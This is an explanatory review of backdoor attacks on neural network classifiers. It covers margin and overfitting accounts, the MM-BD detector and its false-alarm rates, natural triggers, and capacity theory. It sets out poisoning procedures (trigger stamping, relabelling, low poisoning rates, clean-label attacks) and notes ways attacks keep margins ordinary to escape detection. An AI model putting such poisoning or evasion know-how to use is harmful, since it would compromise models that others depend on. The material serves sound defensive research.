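# Backdoor triggers, overfitting and large margins in neural network classifiers

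## Background: margins, overfitting and backdoor attacks

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker has planted in a neural network classifier. The classifier handles ordinary inputs correctly, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it outputs a class the attacker chose. The trigger may be a sticker on a road sign or a faint texture spread over a photograph. Since the rule does not affect ordinary inputs, the usual accuracy test does not expose it.

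Researchers have known how to plant backdoors since at least 2017 but still disagree about what a backdoor is inside a trained network. Some regard it as a form of overfitting that leaves an unusually large margin for the attacker's class, others as a use of spare capacity, and others as the ordinary learning of a strong feature. "Margin" and "overfitting" each have more than one meaning in this literature.

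### Logits and margins

A classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ scores for each input $x$. These scores are the logits, written $g_1(x), \dots, g_K(x)$, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{g_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{g_k(x)}}$$

The margin of class $c$ on the input $x$ is its logit minus the largest logit among the other classes:

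$$m_c(x) = g_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} g_k(x)$$

Suppose a road-sign classifier with three classes gives a photograph a logit of 4 for "stop", 1 for "speed limit" and 0 for "warning". The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the softmax probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The margin of "stop" is 4 − 1 = 3, that of "speed limit" is 1 − 4 = −3, and that of "warning" is 0 − 4 = −4. Only the predicted class can have a positive margin. If every logit doubles, to 8, 2 and 0, the prediction is still "stop", but its margin rises to 6 and its probability to 99.7%.

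All of this concerns one photograph. The maximum margin of a class holds the classifier fixed and ranges over every permitted input:

$$M_c = \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} m_c(x)$$

For colour images, $\mathcal{X}$ contains every possible setting of the pixels, and almost all of these look like static. The "stop" class might have a margin of 3 on a clear photograph of a stop sign, while its maximum margin over all of $\mathcal{X}$ might be 40, reached on a patch of coloured noise. The backdoor detector in *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) uses this maximum margin.

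### Large margins in support vector machines and in deep networks

Large margins have a good name in machine learning, and they owe it mostly to the support vector machine. This is a linear classifier that places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Its score for an input is $w^\top x$, where $w$ is a vector of weights, and the sign of the score decides the class. In the version that Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, use, with labels $y_n$ of +1 or −1, the machine solves

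$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_n w^\top x_n \geq 1 \ \text{ for every training example } n.$$

The distance from a point to the boundary is $|w^\top x| / \|w\|$. When the nearest point's score is fixed at 1, shrinking $w$ increases this distance. In a small example from the same work, the nearest positive points are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), the solution is $w = (0.5, 0.5)$, and the distance from these points to the boundary is $\sqrt{2}$. Multiplying $w$ by ten multiplies every score by ten but leaves the distance unchanged. The distance matters because an example has to move that far before its class changes, and because learning theory links wide separation to fewer errors on new data.

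The phrase "maximum margin" can mislead readers who know support vector machines. Training a support vector machine means finding the weights that give the widest separation of a fixed set of data, whereas computing $M_c$ means holding the weights fixed and searching for the input with the most extreme logits. In the theory of support vector machines, a wide separation is desirable, but that does not imply that a large $M_c$ is.

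Raw logit margins in a deep network are also not divided by $\|w\|$. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that multiplying the top layer's weights by a constant enlarges every margin without changing any classification. Ordinary training has much the same effect. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class, and it never reaches zero. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) explains that, as a result, training keeps lengthening an example's logit vector even after the network classifies it correctly, because a longer vector still lowers the loss.

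Soudry and colleagues proved that when a linear classifier is trained on data that a straight boundary can separate, its weights after $t$ steps of gradient descent behave like $\hat{w} \log t$, where $\hat{w}$ is the support vector machine's solution. The length of the weights grows without limit, while their direction slowly converges to that of $\hat{w}$. They saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the norm of the weights rose from 20.3 to 27.5, while the error on held-out images fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%.

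Clean networks therefore have large margins. *ADS-C* (2026) reports that a clean CIFAR-10 classifier gives its top class a median probability above 0.99999 and leaves about eight parts in ten million for the other nine classes together, which means a margin of at least 14. The corresponding figure for a clean classifier on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, is about 5.

The size of a margin also depends on training settings chosen for other reasons. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, trained small networks on modular arithmetic and measured a variant of the margin that pools all the rival logits. With weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, margins levelled off near $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant in the optimiser. This is about 18.4 at the default value of $\epsilon$. Without weight decay,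 the margins kept growing. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, found that rounding due to limited numerical precision speeds up the late growth of logits in several CIFAR-10 networks. In a small language model, however, logits grew less at the usual precision than at a higher one, with means of 183 and 498 respectively after 100,000 steps.

Learning theory addresses this problem by normalising the margins. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) divide each margin by a measure of how much the network's layers can stretch their inputs. They trained one architecture on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The two networks had similar raw margins, although the second had learned nothing useful, and only their normalised margins were clearly different. A backdoor detector that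 uses raw margins can avoid part of this problem by comparing classes within a single network, since a common rescaling multiplies all of the network's maximum margins by the same factor. Comparing raw margins between two separately trained networks is much harder to justify.

### Three senses of overfitting

In the textbook sense, a model overfits when it is more accurate on its training data than on new data, and the gap between the two accuracies measures how much. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network that ended with no training errors and an 8.9% error rate on held-out images, a gap of 8.9 percentage points.

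Overfitting can also mean memorisation, where a model labels a particular example correctly only because that example was in the training set, and not through any pattern it shares with others. The purest case is training on random labels, where there is nothing to learn except the individual assignments. The network that Bartlett and colleagues trained this way reached zero training error. Memorisation need not produce a wide gap between training and test accuracy, because a network can memorise a few odd examples and still predict well on everything else.

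Overfitting can also mean excessive confidence. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) showed that the networks of its day were no longer well calibrated. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes this miscalibration as overfitting of the loss, in which the loss on test data begins to rise and overconfidence follows.

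A network can become more overconfident while its accuracy improves. In the CIFAR-10 run described above, the loss on held-out images rose from 0.77 to 1.18 between epochs 400 and 4,000, while the error rate fell slightly. The loss on the few images that the network still got wrong increased as the logits grew. Overconfidence can also occur without memorisation. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) proves that even plain logistic regression is overconfident, by an amount that grows with the ratio of input features to training examples. However, *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) finds that newer neural networks tend towards underconfidence on data like their training data.

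"A backdoor is overfitting" is therefore three different claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the other two. Large margins, for instance, are direct evidence about confidence but only indirect evidence about memorisation.

### How a poisoning attack works

The standard method for backdoor attacks comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which considers a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network. The customer specifies the architecture and checks the finished model on a private set of test images. A dishonest trainer has to pass that check and still leave a backdoor in the model. *BadNets* demonstrated the attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

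1. The attacker picks a trigger and a target class, the class that triggered images should receive. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, a spot that is dark in every clean image.
2. The attacker draws a random share of the training images and copies them.
3. The attacker stamps the trigger on each copy and replaces its true label, the source class, with the target class.
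4. The copies join the training set, and the attacker trains the network on the mixture, adjusting settings such as the step size where necessary.

The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker alters. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs from the source classes that the network assigns to the target class. An attacker wants both clean accuracy and the attack success rate to be high.

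Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of source and target digits. The error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, and the attack success rate never fell below 99.91%. They then backdoored a road-sign detector, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detector classified 90.3% of the marked stop signs as speed limits, while its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained detector. It also misclassified a real stop sign near their office, with a Post-it note on it, at 95% confidence. The customer's private test set could not have revealed these backdoors, because it contains only clean images.

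In these experiments, the digit backdoor generalised almost perfectly to triggered test images the network had not seen. Measured against the attacker's labels, there was almost no gap between training and test accuracy. Such a backdoor can therefore be called overfitting only in the sense of memorisation or excessive confidence.

An attacker can succeed with far less control. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who could only add images to the training set of a face recognition system and knew nothing about the model or the other data. About 50 poisoned images among roughly 600,000 (less than 0.01%) gave an attack success rate above 90%. Five were enough when the attacker only wanted the system to accept close variants of one particular image as the target person.

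### Types of trigger

Most experiments on images draw on a small stock of triggers, which Wang and colleagues write as formulas. A patch trigger overwrites part of the image. With a mask $m$ that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and a pattern $u$, the altered image is

$$\tilde{x} = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot u,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. A blended trigger mixes the pattern in at a strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

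$$\tilde{x} = (1 - \alpha m) \odot x + \alpha m \odot u.$$

If a pixel has brightness 0.2 and the pattern has brightness 1 at that point, a patch changes the pixel to 1, while blending at $\alpha = 0.1$ changes it only to 0.28. An additive trigger adds a small perturbation $v$ to the image and clips the result to the permitted range. The additive trigger used most often in later experiments is the "chessboard", a checkered pattern across the whole image that is too weak for a person to notice.

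Other attacks don't use a fixed pattern of pixels. A warped trigger bends the image slightly. An input-dependent trigger differs for every image, which defeats defences that look for one common pattern. Wang and colleagues argue, however, that the different forms still resemble each other in the network's internal representation.

"Clean-label" refers to how the training data is poisoned, not to how the trigger looks. The attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct, so a person who inspects the training set finds no mislabelled images. To make the network rely on the trigger, the attacker may also weaken the features that normally identify the class.

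### What a defender has to work with

Defences differ most in what the defender can see. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, distinguish three situations. A defender who acts during training has the training set, including any poisoned examples, and may control the training procedure. They can search for suspicious examples and remove them, or change the training so that a few bad examples have less influence. But they may not be certain that any part of the data is clean.

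When the classifier is in use, the defender has the trained model and a stream of incoming inputs, any of which may contain the trigger. Miller and colleagues describe a method that superimposes each incoming image on several clean ones and classifies the mixtures. If the predicted class hardly varies, a trigger is probably causing the prediction. At this stage the defender can observe the actual trigger, but only once the attack is under way.

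A post-training defender has the model but no training data, as when someone downloads a classifier or inherits an old system whose data no longer exist. Wang and colleagues add that this defender does not know whether an attack took place, knows nothing about the trigger and has no clean model for the same task to compare with. Many methods assume that the defender can at least gather a small set of clean examples.

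The first task after training is detection, which is measured by the share of backdoored models that a method flags and the share of clean models that it flags by mistake. If no replacement model is available, the second task is repair. A low attack success rate doesn't show that a repair is complete, because the network may still misclassify a triggered stop sign as a warning sign, even if that isn't the attacker's target class. The repaired model should classify triggered inputs correctly and keep its accuracy on clean ones. The maximum margin is of interest to a post-training defender, who has little information, because computing it requires the model's weights but no images.

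## The view that a backdoor is overfitting that shows as a large margin

The detector MM-BD depends on a prediction about what poisoning does to a classifier's logits. Wang and colleagues predict that the maximum margin of the target class $t$ will be much larger than that of any other class $c$:

$$M_t \gg M_c \quad \text{for every } c \neq t$$

They expect this to hold whatever form the trigger takes, and they attribute it to overfitting.

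### How repetition could produce a large margin

On this view, a network can learn a trigger from a small number of images because all the poisoned examples carry the same one. The examples of an ordinary class vary more. Photographs of birds show many species, at different angles and distances and in different light, so no single arrangement of pixels appears in all of them. The poisoned images also contain the ordinary features of their source class, so to fit the false labels, the network has to respond to the trigger strongly enough to outweigh those features.

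Wang and colleagues argue that this repetition causes abnormally large activations in neurons that push the target logit up, which they call boosting, and lowers the logits of all the other classes, which they call suppression. Suppose that, without poisoning, the target logit on some input would be 4 and the highest other logit would be 1. If poisoning raises the target logit to 9 and lowers the highest other logit to −3, the margin grows from 3 to 12, and almost half of the increase comes from suppression.

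They illustrated the idea with inputs that have only two coordinates, so that they could plot each class's margin as a surface. Each of three classes had 500 training points, spread over many small clusters to imitate the variety of natural features. They added either 10 or 100 poisoned points labelled as class 3 and trained a small network with three hidden layers on each resulting dataset. Both networks classified nearly 91% of clean test points correctly. The attack success rate was 92% with 10 poisoned points and 99% with 100. In both networks, the margin of class 3 peaked much higher than those of the other two classes, and the peak stood out more with 100 poisoned points.

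Ten points are less than 1% of that training set, so the effect can occur without heavy poisoning. But the example changes only the number of poisoned points. Without a comparison in which the poisoned points vary as much as natural ones, it doesn't show whether the effect comes from the repeated pattern or from poisoning in general.

The evidence for suppression comes from two CIFAR-10 networks, one clean and one with a single-pixel backdoor whose target class was "deer". For each network, Wang and colleagues searched for the input with the largest "deer" logit, without also minimizing the other logits. The other logits were still much lower in the backdoored network. The networks were trained separately and the comparison used raw logits, so a difference in overall scale could account for part of the gap.

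Their experiments also complicate the boosting half of the account. A small patch produced large activations in a subset of neurons. The chessboard trigger, which changes pixels by only 3/255, raised activations in the layers they examined only slightly above those on clean images, but the target class still usually had an outlying margin. They suggest that such a trigger shifts many neurons moderately. If so, a large margin can build up without any single neuron behaving abnormally, which matters for defences that limit individual neurons.

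### The derivation for a linear classifier

To support the account mathematically, Wang and colleagues consider a linear classifier, in which the logit of class $c$ is $g_c(x) = w_c^\top x$. They assume that training ends with every training example, poisoned ones included, classified as its label demands with a margin of at least $\tau$. Let $x_s$ be a clean image of the source class $s$. The attacker adds the trigger $v$ to it and gives the result the label $t$. The margin assumption for the poisoned image implies

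$$w_t^\top (x_s + v) - w_s^\top (x_s + v) \geq \tau,$$

and for the clean image it implies

$$w_s^\top x_s - w_t^\top x_s \geq \tau.$$

When the two inequalities are added together, every term containing $x_s$ cancels:

$$g_t(v) - g_s(v) = w_t^\top v - w_s^\top v \geq 2\tau.$$

With $\tau = 3$, for example, the source class's logit exceeds the target class's by at least 3 on the clean image, and the target class's logit exceeds the source class's by at least 3 once the trigger is added. The trigger therefore changes the difference between the two logits by at least 6. In a linear classifier, it has this effect on any image, including a black background. Wang and colleagues conclude that the target class's maximum margin is at least $2\tau$, while the training assumption guarantees only $\tau$ for legitimate examples of any class.

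A larger lower bound does not prove a larger maximum. If $\tau = 3$, the maximum is at least 6 for the target class and at least 3 for a clean class, but the clean class's maximum could be 40. The inequality also compares the target class only with the source class. A third class might have a higher logit on $v$ than the target class, which would make the target class's margin on $v$ negative. The bound applies to the full margin only if the attacker has poisoned images from every other class.

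Nor is the figure of $2\tau$ peculiar to backdoors. Take a clean image $x_t$ of the target class and a clean image $x_s$ of the source class. The same two steps give

$$(w_t - w_s)^\top (x_t - x_s) \geq 2\tau,$$

so replacing one photograph with another shifts the logits by at least as much as the trigger is bound to. The trigger differs in how little it has to change to do this. The chessboard pattern achieves the shift by brightening half of the pixels by 3/255. If those pixels go all the way from black to white, the pattern is 85 times as strong, and in a linear classifier the target class then leads the source class by at least $85 \times 2\tau = 170\tau$. That black-and-white chessboard is a permitted image, so a search over all inputs can find it. The difference between two photographs usually contains large changes already and leaves much less room for amplification. This is a better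 reason to expect a large maximum margin than the $2\tau$ bound alone, although it still sets no ceiling for the other classes. It also relies on the trigger being additive. A patch overwrites what was there, so the change it makes differs from image to image, and the terms in the derivation no longer cancel so neatly.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025), co-written by two of MM-BD's developers, describes how a clean class can score higher than the target class. It also starts from a linear classifier, but writes each class's weight vector as a weighted sum of that class's training examples, as in a support vector machine. The target class's sum has an extra term for an example that carries the trigger. If the search is limited to inputs of length one, the largest logit a class can reach equals the length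 of its weight vector.

Suppose the target class's weight vector has a part of length 3 from its clean images and a part of length 4, at right angles to those images, from the trigger. The whole vector has length $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. Another class with no backdoor but very distinctive features might have a weight vector of length 6, which would give it a larger maximum logit than the target class. A detector that looks for the largest maximum logit would then miss the backdoor or flag the wrong class.

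Yang and colleagues propose searching only inputs at right angles to the class's own clean examples. In the linear model, this reduces the maximum of every untouched class to zero and leaves the target class with 4. For deep networks, they approximate the restriction with a penalty, which requires a few clean images per class. They found some support for the assumption that trigger and class features are separable. In a late layer of CIFAR-10 networks with a one-pixel trigger, the similarity between triggered images and clean images of the target class averaged 0.27, while the similarity among the clean images of that class averaged 0.71. For a trigger that reduces the number of colours in the image, these figures were much closer, at 0.63 and 0.73.

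The same experiments contain indirect evidence for suppression. Yang and colleagues ran two versions of their detector, one maximising the margin and the other only the target logit. Both labelled 96% of the clean CIFAR-10 networks as clean, but the margin version caught at least as many backdoored networks as the logit version in every CIFAR-10 setting they compared. In the hardest variant of the one-pixel attack, the margin version caught 94% and the logit version 46%. If backdoors only boosted the target logit, there would be little reason for the margin version to do better.

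### The first-order version for deep networks

A deep network is not linear, so a trigger can have different effects on different images. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023), in *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, restate the argument in terms of slopes. Write $f(x) = g_t(x) - g_s(x)$ for the lead of the target class over the source class, and let $\delta$ be a small additive trigger. If training has again separated the examples by more than $\tau$, then $f(x_s) < -\tau$ on the clean image and $f(x_s + \delta) > \tau$ on the poisoned one. Taylor's theorem gives, for small $\delta$,

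$$f(x_s + \delta) \approx f(x_s) + \delta^\top \nabla f(x_s),$$

where $\nabla f(x_s)$ is the gradient, the vector of slopes of $f$ with respect to each pixel. Since the left side is above $\tau$ and the first term on the right is below $-\tau$, the remaining term has to make up the difference:

$$\delta^\top \nabla f(x_s) > 2\tau.$$

The network's output must therefore be steep in the direction of the trigger, and the smaller the trigger, the steeper it must be. The approximation can fail when the slope changes between the clean image and the triggered one, as it may with a bright patch. A weaker statement holds without the approximation. Since $f$ rises by more than $2\tau$ from $x_s$ to $x_s + \delta$, the average of $\delta^\top \nabla f$ along that path is more than $2\tau$.

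In either form, the result describes a slope near a particular training image, whereas the maximum margin is a value that the network may reach far from any training image. Clean networks also have steep directions. For many images, an attacker with access to a clean network can compute a tiny perturbation that changes one confident prediction into another, and that perturbation satisfies the same inequality. A backdoor is unusual because one fixed $\delta$ works on nearly all images of the source class, which the inequality for a single image does not capture. The derivations make an outlying margin plausible, but experiments are needed to show whether backdoored networks have one.

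### The MM-BD test

MM-BD turns the prediction into a statistical test that needs no images. For a classifier with $K$ classes, it works as follows.

1. For each class, start from an image of random pixels and repeatedly adjust the pixels in the direction that increases the margin fastest, keeping them within the permitted range. This procedure is gradient ascent. It stops when a further step makes almost no difference.
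2. Do this from 30 random starting images and keep the largest margin found. Call it $r_c$ for class $c$.
3. Set aside the largest of these values, $r_{\max}$, and fit a probability distribution to the other $K - 1$. Wang and colleagues use a Gamma distribution, which covers only positive values. It serves as the null distribution and describes how the maximum margins of untouched classes vary.
4. Calculate a p-value for $r_{\max}$. If it is below 0.05, report a backdoor and name the class with the largest margin as the target.

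The first step has to search for the largest margin directly, rather than search for the largest logit and then compute the margin. Wang and colleagues show why with a clean classifier for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. An input that maximises the logit for "plunger" also has a high logit for "drumstick", because the two objects look alike, so the margin of "plunger" is small. Many classes have a similar-looking class like this, so a class without one looks like an outlier even though nobody has attacked the network. Maximising the margin directly avoids features that similar classes share, and most classes then reach a fairly large margin.

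Gradient ascent finds a local maximum, so each $r_c$ may be lower than the true maximum $M_c$. The 30 starts reduce this risk but do not remove it.

The p-value is

$$p = 1 - H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1},$$

where $H_0(r)$ is the probability that a value from the null distribution is at most $r$. The exponent allows for the fact that the test has picked out the largest of many values. If $K - 1$ independent values come from the null distribution, the probability that all of them stay at or below $r_{\max}$ is $H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$, and $p$ is the probability that at least one exceeds it.

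Suppose that a classifier has ten classes and that its largest maximum margin lies at the 99th percentile of the fitted null distribution, so $H_0(r_{\max}) = 0.99$. Then $p = 1 - 0.99^9$, or about 0.086, and the test does not flag the network. Only one in a hundred untouched classes would exceed this margin, but the largest of several margins is more likely to be that high. If $H_0(r_{\max}) = 0.999$, then $p = 1 - 0.999^9$, or about 0.009, and the test flags the network. With ten classes, the largest margin must be beyond roughly the 99.4th percentile for the test to flag the network. With a hundred classes, the exponent is 99, and even $H_0(r_{\max}) = 0.999$ gives a p-value of about 0.094, which is too high for the test to flag the network. However, a hundred classes also supply 99 values for fitting the null distribution, instead of nine.

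In principle, a threshold of 0.05 should produce false alarms for 5% of clean networks, but there are two reasons to expect more. First, the largest of $K$ values follows $H_0^K$, not $H_0^{K-1}$, which raises the rate to about 5.5% for ten classes. Second, and more seriously, the test always leaves out the largest value when fitting the null distribution, even if the network is clean. The fitted distribution is therefore too low, and the omitted value looks more extreme than it is.

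Measured false alarm rates are indeed higher. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.05 flagged 11.3% of clean classifiers. They attributed this to having only nine values to fit. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 eliminated these false alarms but reduced the share of backdoored classifiers detected from 91.3% to 82.3%. Yang and colleagues later ran MM-BD five times on each of ten clean networks per dataset. False alarms occurred in 14% of runs on CIFAR-10, 24% on GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes) and 22% on a 40-class part of TinyImageNet, so more classes did not reduce false alarms in those tests. A p-value from MM-BD is therefore better read as a score than as an exact probability.

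### Large margins in clean networks

Class imbalance can cause a large margin even without a backdoor. If most of the training images show trucks, the network may become overconfident about trucks. Wang and colleagues tested this on clean CIFAR-10 networks by fixing nine classes at 1,000 images each and increasing the number of truck images. MM-BD tolerated moderate imbalance but gave false alarms when the imbalance was severe. The researchers argue that trainers commonly correct for imbalance by showing the network rare classes more often.

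Poisoning creates a slight class imbalance because it adds images to the target class. In Wang and colleagues' usual patch attack on CIFAR-10, 500 poisoned images join the 5,000 genuine ones in that class. To test whether this imbalance explained the large margin, they built a poisoned training set with exactly 4,000 images in every class. The resulting network had a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$, so the backdoor produced a large margin without the imbalance, although imbalance can also produce one.

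The two causes also differ in their effect on accuracy. Wang, Miller and Kesidis describe a backdoor as "malicious overfitting" and contrast it with overfitting from class imbalance or from training for too long, both of which can noticeably reduce accuracy on new data. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on a set in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. It classified 73.4% of a balanced test set correctly, against 93.2% for a network trained on the full balanced data, although part of that gap may come from the smaller number of training images. A successful backdoor leaves accuracy on clean images almost unchanged, so a defender with labelled test images can use accuracy to tell the two causes apart, but MM-BD was meant to work without such images.

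An accurate network with no backdoor can also have a large margin. Wang and colleagues trained a clean CIFAR-10 network with an extra loss term that rewarded a large maximum margin for one class. Its clean accuracy was 91.4%, about the same as that of ordinary networks, but MM-BD flagged it as backdoored with a p-value of $1.2 \times 10^{-11}$. They reply that an honest trainer would have no reason to use such a loss. This is a fair defence of the detector in practice, but not of the view that a large margin is the same thing as a backdoor.

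A backdoor also doesn't need a large margin. An attacker who controls training can add the opposite term to keep the target class's margin ordinary, and *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a clean-label attack that leaves the margin within the range of the other classes. Even simple attacks are harder to detect when the attacker poisons as few images as possible. Yang and colleagues explain that the trigger may then contribute too little to the margin to stand out from the class's natural features. This fits the idea that repetition enlarges the margin, but it also means a trigger can work before the margin becomes an outlier.

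### Natural triggers

Some clean networks respond to triggers that nobody planted. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, define a natural backdoor as a fixed way of altering inputs that makes a normally trained model misclassify them, although a human would still assign them to their original class. They searched 56 models downloaded from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, adding a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels to images of 224 by 224 caused 93.8% of 50,000 test images to be classified as a single class. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the classification of 90% of the test reviews. They attribute these weaknesses mainly to the composition of the training data, and less to the architecture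 and the training procedure.

Natural triggers are a problem for the margin account whether or not they come with outlying margins. If they do, MM-BD will give false alarms on clean networks. If they don't, a trigger can be highly effective without the outlying margin that supposedly explains its effect. The second case seems to be more common. Twenty of the models that Tao and colleagues examined were CIFAR-10 classifiers, and MM-BD does not flag most clean CIFAR-10 classifiers. These experiments did not check the same networks for both natural triggers and outlying margins, so the comparison is only suggestive. Several classes in a clean network might also have natural triggers and correspondingly large margins, in which case none would stand out because MM-BD compares the classes' margins with each other.

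Wang and colleagues acknowledge that natural features can be so uniform within a class that they act as an "intrinsic" backdoor, which is hard to tell from a planted one, and that ruling out such cases in general is an open problem. The idea comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers on point clouds, which record an object as a set of points in space. A trigger here is a small cluster of extra points, like those a ball carried by a pedestrian might produce. Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021) found in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers* that some clean classifiers assigned most objects of one class to another class when a single extra point was placed near each object.

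Xiang and colleagues looked for ways to distinguish these cases from real attacks. The attacker chooses the location of a planted trigger, while an intrinsic trigger tends to lie close to the surface of objects in the target class, probably because the two classes resemble each other, and its best location differs from object to object. In their experiments, a test based only on how close the extra point had to be to the source objects gave p-values below 0.05 for four of nine clean classifiers. When they combined that distance with the other two clues, the test gave p-values below 0.05 for none of the nine clean classifiers and eight of the nine attacked ones.

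MM-BD cannot use this solution because it has no clean objects for measuring distances or comparing locations. When Wang and colleagues applied MM-BD to point clouds, it correctly identified eight of ten clean classifiers as clean and detected seven of ten attacked ones. They suggest intrinsic backdoors as a reason for the weaker result.

Some clean models are also hard to classify for detectors that don't use margins. In TrojAI, a programme run by the research agency of the US intelligence community, several teams competed to identify backdoored models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, found that in nine of the first twelve rounds, between 4% and 14% of clean models were misclassified by at least half of the teams' detectors. Many of these models had undergone stronger adversarial training, in which the network is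 trained on deliberately perturbed inputs, and in one round half of them shared a single training dataset. Reese and colleagues did not establish that these models contained natural triggers, and the detectors may have generalised poorly to unusual training conditions. Still, they conclude from the programme as a whole that natural triggers make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from an attacked one.

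### Training with differential privacy

If overfitting causes the large margin, limiting overfitting during training might remove it. Wang and colleagues tried differentially private training, which is designed to limit what can be learned from a model about any single training example. At each step, it caps each example's influence on the weights and then adds random noise.

Wang and colleagues used private training on five CIFAR-10 networks, with data poisoned by a small patch. The maximum margins of all classes shrank considerably, but the target class still stood out, and MM-BD detected all five attacks. MM-BD compares classes within one network, so a general reduction in margins does not affect it much. They argue that private training may reduce overfitting to the exact pattern, but that a working backdoor still needs a response strong enough to override an image's other features.

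The networks in this test classified clean images poorly, with about 58% accuracy compared with about 91% after ordinary training. The attack success rate was 87.6%. The noise was also fairly weak, because more noise severely reduced attack success. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a backdoor and its large margin would survive strong privacy protection, but it suggests that the large margin doesn't depend on the network giving exceptional weight to a few images. The cap applies to each image separately, so the small contributions from hundreds of images with the same patch and false label still add up.

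## The view that a backdoor is memorised in a model's spare capacity

The overfitting account concerns how strongly a trained network responds to a trigger, while a second account concerns whether a model has the capacity to hold a backdoor at all. A classifier only has to be right on inputs that occur naturally. If it is flexible enough, it can also give arbitrary answers on inputs that never occur naturally, such as stop signs with one particular yellow square, and an attacker can choose those answers. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) formalises this idea and gives exact conditions for when an attack is possible.

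### The attack as a formal problem

The theory covers classifiers with two classes, +1 and −1. A distribution $\mathcal{D}$ describes how often each input occurs naturally, and a true rule $h^*$ gives every input its correct label. The learner chooses a classifier from a fixed family $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear classifiers, and this family contains $h^*$. The learner uses empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing a member of $\mathcal{H}$ that makes as few errors as possible on the training set.

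A patch function turns an ordinary input into a triggered one. Despite the name, it can be any kind of alteration, including a faint additive pattern. It only has to leave the true label alone:

$$h^*(\text{patch}(x)) = h^*(x) \quad \text{with probability 1 for } x \text{ drawn from } \mathcal{D}.$$

A stop sign with a sticker on it, for example, is still a stop sign.

The attacker knows $\mathcal{D}$, $h^*$ and the set of permitted patch functions. They pick a target class $t$, a patch function and a number $m$. They then draw $m$ natural inputs from the other class, apply the patch function, label the results $t$ and add them to the clean training data. The attack succeeds if it meets two conditions.

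1. Some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ fits the whole training set, including the poisoned examples, without a single error.
2. However many clean examples there are, the learner ends up, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, with a classifier $\hat{h}$ that assigns at least a share $1 - \varepsilon$ of new triggered inputs to $t$.

If there are enough clean examples, a classifier that fits them all will also have high clean accuracy.

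### Memorisation capacity

Manoj and Blum measure the room for a backdoor as follows. A family $\mathcal{H}$ can memorise $k$ irrelevant sets on top of $h^*$ if there are $k$ non-empty, non-overlapping sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ such that, for every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$, some $\hat{h}$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$\hat{h}(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\hat{h}(x) = h^*(x)\right] = 1.$$

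The memorisation capacity is the largest $k$ for which this is possible. The first condition means that each set can receive either label. The second requires that this does not reduce accuracy on natural inputs, which is only possible if natural inputs fall into these sets with probability zero.

The memorisation capacity measures the flexibility a family of classifiers has left once a classifier has learned its proper task. It is never larger than the VC dimension, a standard measure of the family's total flexibility that counts how many points the family can label in every possible way.

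"Memorise" here means learning one label for an entire set of images, such as all stop signs with the yellow square, rather than labels for individual training examples. The set includes signs that were not in the training data, so a backdoor that uses spare capacity can generalise to new triggered images, as the digit backdoors of Gu and colleagues did.

### Why spare capacity is sufficient and necessary

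Only sets that the attacker can reach with a permitted patch function matter for an attack. Applying a patch function to all natural inputs of the non-target class gives a set of triggered inputs. Manoj and Blum's Theorem 9 states that if $\mathcal{H}$ can memorise at least one such triggered set on top of $h^*$, a successful attack exists. The number of poisoned examples it needs is of the order of

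$$m \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\text{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

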